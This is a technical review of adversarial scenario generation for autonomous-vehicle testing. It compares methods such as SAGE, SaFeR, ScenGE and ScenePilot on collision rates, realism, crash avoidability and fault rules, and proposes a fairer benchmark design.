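If the car ahead holds its speed, the tested vehicle only has to lose its speed advantage before the gap closes. With a gap $s$, a closing speed $\Delta v$ and a reaction time $t_r$, the braking it needs is

$$b=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(s-\Delta v\,t_r)}$$

The cut-in leaves a gap of 12 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s. A controller that brakes at once needs a deceleration of 25/24 = 1.04 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 7 m and the required deceleration rises to 25/14 = 1.79 m/s². The table also gives the required deceleration for smaller gaps.

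| Gap at the cut-in | No delay | 0.6 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 1.04 m/s² | 1.39 m/s² | 1.79 m/s² |
| 8 m | 1.56 m/s² | 2.50 m/s² | 4.17 m/s² |
| 6 m | 2.08 m/s² | 4.17 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² |
| 4 m | 3.13 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² | Cars collide first |

A real car can't brake at 12.5 m/s². At 4 m, the cars collide after 0.8 seconds, so a driver who takes a second to react hasn't yet touched the brake. Steering would come too late as well.

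These figures depend on the car ahead holding its speed. If that car cuts in at 12 m and immediately brakes at 2 m/s², the tested vehicle must brake at 6.1 m/s² after a one-second delay. If the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², the tested vehicle would need 12.1 m/s², and braking can't prevent the crash.

They also depend on when the reaction time starts. Suppose the merging car begins to drift sideways two seconds before it is 4 m ahead in the tested vehicle's lane. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap is 14 m when the drift begins. A driver who notices the drift and reacts a second later has 9 m left and needs to brake at only 1.39 m/s², so a cut-in that seemed unavoidable is easy to avoid. Zeng and colleagues start the reaction time once the adversary has moved more than 0.5 m sideways for 0.4 seconds.

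### Escape paths, reachable sets and reference drivers

In heavier traffic or on a curve, a braking formula isn't enough, and the most direct evidence that a crash was avoidable is a path that avoids it. STRIVE searches for such a path after each attack. Zeng and colleagues generate one as part of the scene, with a reaction time of 0.6 seconds. Their path must keep the tested vehicle on the road and free of all contact, except from vehicles that hit it from behind.

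The search for an escape path uses the adversary's full future motion, so the path it finds may swerve into a gap that no driver could have predicted. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tried plain braking in the lane, which doesn't depend on that information. Braking avoided a collision in all 284 of their valid scenes and never required a deceleration above 2.0 m/s². Finding no escape path is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search may have missed a path that exists.

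Reachable sets address that weakness by considering every position the vehicle could get to within its physical limits. If every possible course leads to a collision, the crash is unavoidable. *SaFeR* expresses this as

$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is a way of driving from state $s$, and $h$ is −1 while the two vehicles are more than 0.3 m apart and 16 otherwise. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum picks the best way of driving. $V^*$ is therefore −1 if some way of driving stays clear throughout, and 16 if none does.

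Calculating this exactly would mean trying every way of driving, so SaFeR estimates it with a neural network trained on 300,000 simulated interactions. The estimate can be wrong in either direction. The definition also leaves out reaction time. An exact calculation would therefore classify the 4 m cut-in as avoidable, because the tested vehicle needs to brake at only 3.13 m/s² if it brakes immediately.

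Testers can make the assumptions explicit by running the scene with a reference driver, a standard model with a fixed reaction time and braking limit. They blame the controller only if the reference driver avoids the crash, as Xiao and colleagues do. A reference driver with a one-second delay and a braking limit of 4 m/s² can avoid a crash in the cut-in at any gap above 8.1 m. With a 0.6-second delay and a limit of 8 m/s², that threshold falls to 4.6 m. Whether the controller is at fault therefore depends on the chosen reference driver, and a computer that reacts faster than a person could avoid crashes that the reference driver can't.

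These tests give a yes-or-no result, but avoidable scenes vary greatly in difficulty, as in the braking scenes from Zeng and colleagues. A collision in an easy scene is much stronger evidence against a controller than one in a hard scene.

### Fault rules and the car that stopped too cautiously

Benchmarks usually assign fault with rules that are quicker to apply. Distelzweig and colleagues adapted theirs from nuPlan. They consider the situation at the moment of contact:

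| Situation at contact | Is the tested vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| It is stationary (below 0.1 m/s) | No |
| The other vehicle is stationary | Yes |
| The other vehicle is ahead and the gap is closing at more than 0.5 m/s | Yes |
| The other vehicle is behind | Only if the tested vehicle is changing lanes |
| The contact is from the side | Only if the tested vehicle is changing lanes |
| The other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist | Yes |

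"Ahead" means within a 60-degree cone in front. A car counts as changing lanes only if it overlaps at least two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 m, so that cars on bends or narrow roads aren't wrongly blamed.

In the TeraSim crash described earlier, a car ran into Autoware as Autoware slowly pulled away after stopping for a cut-in. Under BehaviorBench's rules, Autoware would not be at fault, because it was moving, the other car was behind it, and there is no lane change in either account of the crash. It would also not be at fault if it had still been stationary when the car hit it.

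Sun and colleagues suggest that Autoware could have reduced the risk by not stopping completely or by accelerating sooner. If the cut-in had been the 12 m one, slowing from 15 to 10 m/s would have been enough. The rules can't detect an unnecessary stop because it happens before the contact. Zeng and colleagues' avoidability test wouldn't count the crash either, since it excludes impacts from behind.

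BehaviorBench would still score the planner zero for this scene, because any collision ends the run and the planner would not have reached its goal. But it would list the failure as an unfinished trip rather than an at-fault crash.

Under the rules, a controller can also be at fault for a crash it could not avoid. In the 4 m cut-in, the tested vehicle is at fault because it hits a car directly ahead while the gap is closing at 5 m/s, but a driver with a one-second reaction time could not have responded before the impact. A tester can catch both errors by recording how hard the controller braked and how hard it needed to brake to avoid the crash. For rear impacts, the tester can also rerun the scene with a driver that pulls away normally and see whether the following car still hits it.

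### Setting attack strength against realism

A stronger attack usually means less realistic driving, and most generators set the balance between attack strength and realism in advance. SAGE lets the tester change that balance for each run. SAGE controls one adversary, which follows a fixed path during the run, and uses Waymo scenes in MetaDrive.

SAGE fine-tunes two copies of DenseTNT, the path predictor that CAT also uses. One copy's reward is 90% danger and 10% realism, and the other's is the reverse. A collision 2.4 seconds into an eight-second path earns 7 points for danger, and an earlier one earns more. A near miss with the cars' centres 3 m apart earns 0.55. The realism part of the reward subtracts the motion and behavioural penalties described above.

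Each copy learns from pairs of its own proposed paths, one preferred to the other. A path that stays on the road and clear of bystanders is always preferred to one that doesn't, however dangerous the other is. Between two acceptable paths, the one with the higher reward is preferred if the difference exceeds 0.2. Without the rule about the road and bystanders, the average penalty for crossing solid lines rose from 1.08 to 11.65. Since each crossing adds 50 points, the share of scenes with a crossing probably rose from about 2% to 23%. The attacks also became less effective without the rule, as the collision rate fell from 76% to 66%.

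To mix the two copies, the program averages their internal parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.75, a parameter that is 0.2 in the realistic copy and 0.6 in the adversarial one becomes 0.5 in the mixed network. This network proposes a set of paths, and the program picks the best one according to the tester's weighting of danger and realism. Averaging the two copies' finished paths instead can produce a path that goes through a parked car, because one copy may pass the car on the left and the other on the right.

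Averaging the parameters of two networks works here, the SAGE paper argues, because both started as copies of the same network and have changed only slightly; normally it would produce nonsense. The paper proves a limit on how much reward the averaged network can lose compared with one trained for the chosen balance. This limit grows with the square of the distance between the two copies' parameters. But the proof assumes that the reward has a single smooth peak in the region around those parameters, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

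The table shows the results at three settings, from most realistic (0) to most adversarial (1). The penalties are from the runs against the replay driver and hardly differ for the other drivers.

| Setting | Collisions: replay | Collisions: Intelligent Driver Model | Collisions: learned controller | Collisions: rule-based expert | Behavioural penalty | Motion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
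| 0 | 16.3% | 13.9% | 11.2% | 4.9% | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 50.4% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 11.1% | 0.48 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 76.2% | 33.5% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 1.43 | 2.48 |

Against replay, the middle setting looks like a good compromise because it triples the collision rate with only a small loss of realism. Going from the middle to the maximum setting adds another 26 percentage points but triples the behavioural penalty. Against the learned controller, the first half of the range adds only 2.5 points and the second adds almost 15. A tester who chose the middle setting from the replay results would therefore get a weak attack on a controller that can respond. Some collisions at setting 0 may have nothing to do with the adversary, but the table has no results for unaltered scenes to check this against.

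Networks trained separately for a single balance give more points on the curve against replay. Three of them reached collision rates of 51%, 58% and 67%, with behavioural penalties of 0.44, 0.55 and 0.79. The penalty therefore rises slowly with the collision rate at first, then faster. The 51% network did about as well as SAGE's middle setting, so mixing seems to work almost as well as training a new network.

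The curve may make SAGE look better than it is, because the experiments use the same 370 scenes to train the two copies and to generate attacks. The penalties are also a weak check on realism, since SAGE is trained to keep them low. The Wasserstein distances from recorded driving are a more independent check, but their results are mixed. From setting 0 to setting 1, the distance rises from 1.46 to 2.10 for acceleration and from 0.054 to 0.184 for turning rate, but falls from 9.31 to 8.09 for speed, so the most aggressive setting would be the most realistic if judged by speed alone.

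## What side-by-side comparisons show

Most of the success rates so far each come from testing a single method on scenes and controllers its developers chose. Four recent papers compare several methods on the same scenes, including a new one of their own. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* introduces SAGE, *SaFeR* introduces the method of that name, Liu and colleagues introduce ScenGE, and Ruan and colleagues introduce ScenePilot. Each new method does well in its own paper's table.

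| | SAGE | SaFeR | ScenGE | ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | MetaDrive | Waymax | CARLA | CARLA |
| Maps | Waymo | Waymo, nuPlan | SafeBench routes | SafeBench routes |
| Methods compared | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Scenes per method | 370 | 1,000 from each dataset | 800 | 800 |
| Controllers | Replay, Intelligent Driver Model, one learned, one rule-based | Replay, Diffusion Planner | SAC, PPO, TD3 | SAC, PPO, TD3 |
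| Adversaries in the new method | One | One | One, plus four altered vehicles | One |
| Computing budget | 100 optimisation steps for KING, 50 for AdvTrajOpt | Ten runs with different random seeds, no times given | 0.024 GPU-hours per scene | About 15 hours per traffic situation on two GPUs |

### SafeBench, the shared CARLA benchmark

Xu, Ding and colleagues published SafeBench in 2022 so that different attacks could run under the same conditions in CARLA. The two CARLA papers use ten fixed routes for each of eight SafeBench traffic situations: an obstacle on a straight road, an obstacle in a turn, lane changing, passing, red-light running, an unprotected left turn, a right turn and crossing a junction. SafeBench reports the collision rate and an overall score that combines ten measures of safety, progress and smoothness, with lower scores meaning worse driving.

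Learning-to-Collide, AdvSim, the CARLA Scenario Generator and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization are the four standard methods. They date from 2022 or earlier and now serve mainly as baselines. ChatScene, SCSG and ScenGE are newer and write their scenes as program code. Each figure in the table is an average over SAC, PPO and TD3.

| Method | Collision rate: Ruan and colleagues | Collision rate: Liu and colleagues | Overall score: Ruan and colleagues | Overall score: Liu and colleagues |
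|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 58.4% | 40.1% | 0.619 | 0.712 |
| AdvSim | 58.6% | 41.7% | 0.620 | 0.706 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 62.7% | 44.0% | 0.596 | 0.690 |
| CARLA Scenario Generator | 67.6% | 49.3% | 0.573 | 0.665 |
| SCSG | 73.4% | – | 0.544 | – |
| ScenGE | 82.0% | 82.0% | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| ChatScene | 83.1% | 75.1% | 0.482 | 0.548 |
| ScenePilot | 89.3% | – | 0.476 | – |

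Both papers rank the four old methods in the same order by collision rate, but this is weak confirmation because the two sets of figures probably share a source. Within a traffic situation, the gap between the papers' figures is almost always the same for all four methods. In left turns, for example, Liu and colleagues report collision rates exactly 36.5 points lower than Ruan and colleagues do for every method, and in turns with an obstacle, exactly 6.9 points higher. This pattern holds for 30 of the 32 combinations of method and situation, and separate simulation runs would almost never differ so regularly.

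The papers disagree about whether ScenGE or ChatScene is stronger. Ruan and colleagues say they ran all methods in the same simulator with matched budgets. But their overall scores for ScenGE match the published ones to the third decimal in all eight situations, so they almost certainly copied those scores rather than rerunning ScenGE. They report a collision rate for ChatScene that is eight points higher than in the ScenGE paper, so the reversal comes from a change in ChatScene's result.

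ScenePilot's lead also varies by situation. It has the highest collision rate in five of the eight and ties with SCSG in a sixth, but ChatScene has a higher rate when passing (93% against 89%), and both ChatScene and ScenGE have higher rates when crossing a junction (86% against 79%).

The separate measures behind the overall score can be misleading. Under ScenGE's attacks, the tested vehicle ran red lights less often than under the four older methods (0.23 against 0.30–0.33 on SafeBench's scale). But it also completed only 47% of its route on average, compared with 80–82%, and a car that crashes partway reaches fewer traffic lights.

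Computing time differs greatly too. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report 0.024 GPU-hours per scene for ScenGE, 0.06 for AdvSim, 0.13 for Adversarial Trajectory Optimization and 0.17 for Learning-to-Collide. The ScenGE figure is for batches of 100 scenes, which spread the computing time for each language-model script over 20 variations. ScenePilot's training takes up to 30 GPU-hours per 100 scenes it keeps, or 0.3 per scene, on the same type of graphics card. In that time, ScenGE could generate 12 scenes and keep the most dangerous one, which might well close the seven-point gap.

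### What happens when the tested vehicle reacts

The SAGE paper compares seven methods on recorded scenes with one adversary. Every method generates its attack against a recording of how the controller drove, so each attack is tested on the controller it was made for.

Besides SAGE, CAT and KING, the comparison includes four other methods. "Rule" draws a smooth curve through points from both vehicles' paths. AdvTrajOpt is another name for Adversarial Trajectory Optimization. SEAL gives the adversary learned driving skills, and GOOSE uses reinforcement learning to reshape the adversary's path. The first four columns of numbers show collision rates. The last two come from the replay runs, with line crossings calculated from the paper's penalty of 50 points per crossing.

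| Method | Replay | Intelligent Driver Model | Learned controller | Rule-based expert | Behavioural penalty | Solid-line crossings per 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 100% | 60.5% | 65.6% | 24.2% | 2.80 | 15 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 43.5% | 30.3% | 18.2% | 8.94 | 18 |
| SAGE, strongest setting | 76.2% | 33.5% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 1.43 | 2 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 70.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 4.50 | 20 |
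| SEAL | 63.9% | 33.7% | 31.4% | 19.5% | 3.02 | 23 |
| KING | 40.9% | 16.5% | 19.1% | 16.4% | 5.88 | 12 |
| GOOSE | 36.1% | 16.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 4.72 | 29 |

Every method loses most of its success against the rule-based expert, which predicts where nearby vehicles will go and slows down when it expects a collision. The differences between methods also shrink. CAT leads SAGE by 19 points against replay but by only two against the learned controller, and SAGE is slightly ahead against the expert. With 370 scenes, the difference between two rates near 20% has a random error of about three points, so tests against the expert don't reliably distinguish CAT, SAGE, SEAL and AdvTrajOpt, whose rates against replay range from 64% to 95%.

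Rule is the most successful method against all four drivers, and GOOSE is the least. But Rule's motion penalty is above 110 against the learned controller and the expert. A penalty of 2 is nearly perfect, so many of these attacks must involve motion that no car could produce.

KING's low position is weak evidence about KING itself, because the SAGE paper tested its own version of KING, with SAGE's reward in place of the original costs. The distance between that version's speeds and recorded speeds is 255, while the other methods score between 6 and 14. If the unit is metres per second, 255 would be an average error of more than 900 km/h, so some generated paths must have been broken.

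The realism ranking also depends on the measure. SAGE has by far the fewest line crossings and the lowest behavioural penalty at its strongest setting, but its training rewarded both. It ranks sixth of seven on distance from recorded accelerations, just behind Rule and ahead of GOOSE.

### Collisions and solvable scenes give opposite rankings

*SaFeR* measures collision rate using a tested vehicle that replays its path. The solution rate is how often Diffusion Planner, a reactive learned planner, copes with the same scenes. In every scene, the adversary is a vehicle that the dataset marks as interacting with the tested one.

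The other methods are ReGentS, Safe-Sim, FREA and Adv-BMT. FREA, like SaFeR, is designed to leave the tested vehicle a way to avoid a collision. Adv-BMT generates scenes backward in time. The speed mismatch measures how much the adversary's speeds differ from the recorded ones.

| Method | Collision rate: Waymo | Collision rate: nuPlan | Solution rate: Waymo | Solution rate: nuPlan | Speed mismatch: Waymo | Speed mismatch: nuPlan |
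|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 87.7% | 32.4% | 31.0% | 0.251 | 0.287 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 80.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 61.7% | 51.0% | 53.4% | 0.259 | 0.291 |
| Safe-Sim | 61.6% | 74.9% | 54.9% | 61.5% | 0.197 | 0.201 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 59.0% | 71.9% | 69.1% | 0.213 | 0.225 |

The methods rank in the same order on both datasets by solution rate and speed mismatch, but not by collision rate. On collision rate, ReGentS beats Safe-Sim by 12 points on Waymo scenes but loses by 13 on nuPlan scenes. Rankings by realism or solvability may therefore carry over to new maps better than rankings by collisions, although two datasets are little evidence.

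Adv-BMT causes the most collisions and leaves the fewest solvable scenes. *SaFeR* concludes that most of Adv-BMT's collisions are unavoidable in theory. The solution rate doesn't prove this, because Diffusion Planner may fail in scenes that a better driver could handle, and testers want to find such scenes. A high solution rate can mean either that the attack was fair or that it was easy, and a method that left every scene unchanged would probably score best on this measure.

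The comparison also favors SaFeR because Diffusion Planner drove the tested vehicle in a third of the training data for SaFeR's avoidability network. The network was therefore trained on how this planner avoids collisions. Testing with a second reactive planner, not used in that training, would give a fairer solution rate.

### Attacks made for one controller and used on another

The SafeBench averages combine controllers with very different collision rates. Ruan and colleagues report that Learning-to-Collide's scenes caused collisions in 64% of runs with SAC and 36% with PPO. When crossing a junction, SAC collided in 75% of runs and PPO in none, but in lane changes PPO collided in every run and SAC in 60%. The ranking of methods also depends on the controller. Against SAC, Adversarial Trajectory Optimization beats the CARLA Scenario Generator by 81% to 73%, but on the average of three controllers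 it trails by five points.

A more demanding test ran seven controllers through 100 left-turn scenes from ScenePilot and 100 from KING. Both methods had generated their scenes against CARLA's autopilot.

| Controller | KING | ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot (the original target) | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent, rule-based | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 | 20% | 57% |
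| SAC | 60% | 79% |
| PPO | 96% | 88% |
| Average | 38% | 49% |

The autopilot was the target, yet it was among the controllers that collided least. In AdvSim's results, by contrast, P3 collided most in scenes made for it. An attack can therefore transfer as much because the second controller is weak as because the attack is general. BehaviorAgent's identical rates even suggest that it struggles with this left turn whatever the adversary does. Running all seven controllers on the same routes without an adversary would settle whether weak controllers explain the transfer.

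ScenePilot's average lead of 11 points comes mostly from its results against TD3 and SAC. Against PPO, KING leads by eight points, about twice the random error. KING's 0% against AIM-BEV shows how much the target matters. In its original experiments, with one adversary designed for AIM-BEV, KING succeeded in 86% of searches.

Liu and colleagues also recreated two scenes similar to ScenGE's on a closed road and ran a real car through each one 15 times at limited speed. In the first scene, the car reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction in 11 runs. In the second, it did not change its path for a scooter in a left turn in 9 runs. These failures show that the scenes can challenge a real vehicle, but not that ScenGE finds better scenes than the other methods, because the team ran no scenes from those methods on the road.

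### Comparing methods by what a controller learns

Another way to compare generators is to train a controller on each one's scenes and see how well it drives. The SAGE team did this with 300 training scenes and 70 test scenes. The table shows collision rates, with training scenes in rows and test scenes in columns.

| Trained on | SAGE scenes | CAT scenes | Rule scenes | Unaltered recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
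| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% | 16% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% | 18% |
| Rule | 33% | 35% | 29% | 13% |
| Recordings only | 44% | 45% | 46% | 23% |

Each trained controller does best on attacks from its own generator, although the margins are small, so testing a controller only on scenes from that generator would always make the method look best. Collision rates can also fall because a controller drives too cautiously. The controller trained on Rule's scenes has the lowest collision rate on unaltered recordings, but it averages 6.0 m/s and completes 63% of the route, compared with 9.3 m/s and 77% for the controller trained on SAGE's scenes.

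Ruan and colleagues trained SAC further on scenes from the first eight routes of each traffic situation and tested it on the last two. Its collision rate fell from 85% to 13% with ChatScene's scenes and to 7% with ScenePilot's. Training on ChatScene's scenes worked better for obstacles, with a collision rate of 5% against 20% on straight roads, but ScenePilot's worked far better for lane changes (12.5% against 55%) and left turns (7.5% against 40%). With about 40 test scenes per situation, the gaps for lane changes and left turns are unlikely to be chance. Training on both sets of scenes might work better than training on either alone.

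These results look better than they should because of how the team chose the final controller. During training, they tested a saved version every 50 rounds and reported the one with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They set that minimum because long training can teach the controller simply to stop.

### Why rates from different papers can't be ranked

The four papers' headline collision rates are 89% for ScenePilot, 82% for ScenGE and 76% for both SAGE and SaFeR, but ranking them would be meaningless because the tested vehicles differ. SAGE and SaFeR report rates for vehicles that replay a recording and can't brake. ScenePilot and ScenGE report rates for controllers that can brake but receive only four numbers about their surroundings.

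Selection also raises the rates. ScenePilot trains for 3,000 runs on each route, and Ruan and colleagues keep the ten most dangerous. If a controller crashed by chance in 1% of runs, about 30 of the 3,000 would be crashes, so all ten of the runs kept could be chance crashes. The SAGE team started with 500 scenes and removed 130 in which the adversary's original path was too short or already crossed the map's boundaries. SaFeR instead uses scenes with complex interactions between vehicles.

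The same method can get very different results in different experiments. With attacks based on one earlier run, CAT made a trained controller collide in 62% of scenes in its own experiment but 30% in the SAGE paper's experiment, probably because the controllers differed.

### Does adding adversaries help at equal cost?

None of the comparisons above varies the number of adversaries while keeping the maps, controller and computing budget fixed. Liu and colleagues altered two, four or six vehicles on the same routes, but these vehicles supported a single adversary. The LLM-attacker experiments used the same scenes and controllers throughout, but adding adversaries increased the computing time per scene.

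KING's experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it used the same routes and controller throughout and apparently the same limit of 180 seconds of GPU time per route. The searches succeeded less often as the number of adversaries rose, but each added vehicle also gives a search another way to fail. The experiment doesn't show how many different faults the searches found.

LLM-attacker's figures show why the budget matters. The table gives collisions per hour, calculated from LLM-attacker's computing times and its collision rates against the trained controller, assuming an unlimited supply of similar scenes. The last column adds two seconds per scene for running the simulation, a figure chosen only for illustration.

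| Adversaries | Collisions per 1,000 scenes | Collisions per hour, generation only | Collisions per hour, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 8,100 | 736 |
| 2 | 508 | 7,034 | 809 |
| 5 | 548 | 3,653 | 777 |

Five adversaries work best when methods are compared per scene, one works best when they are compared on generation time, and two work best once the simulation takes two seconds. Using more adversaries makes more sense with a slower simulator or controller, because the extra search time is a smaller share of the total time. The best number for a small learned planner may therefore be too low for a full driving system.

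### A fairer experiment

A fair test would start with scenes that contain at least five vehicles able to reach the tested vehicle. Each method would generate attacks in every scene with one, two, three and five adversaries, while the remaining vehicles follow the same reactive model in every run. Every controller would also drive each scene without an attack, to show which crashes happen anyway.

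Experimenters should compare methods twice, once with equal numbers of attempts and once with equal computing time. The first comparison shows how much an additional adversary contributes to a test. In the second, slower methods get fewer attempts. Computing time has to include training, simulation and discarded scenes, or most of the search done by methods like ScenePilot would not be counted.

The main result should be the number of distinct avoidable failures. A crash would count as avoidable only if a reference driver avoids it in the same scene. The experimenters would group the avoidable crashes by the adversary's manoeuvre and the controller's mistake. If one method causes 240 avoidable crashes of six kinds and another causes 110 of eleven kinds, the second has probably found more faults.

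Developers should tune their methods on one set of maps and run the final test on others, ideally from a different city and including a junction converted from OpenStreetMap. To measure how well attacks transfer between controllers, the experimenters would replay the attacks made for each controller against all the others. They would also run a new search for each controller, to avoid the bias that comes from reusing attacks.

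Detecting a smaller difference between methods takes more scenes. Each method needs about 1,400 independent scenes to give an experiment an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 35% from one of 30%, nearly four times as many as in the SAGE comparison. Using the same scenes for every method can lower that number, because some scenes are hard for all the methods. Searches that involve chance should also be run several times with different random seeds, as in *SaFeR*.
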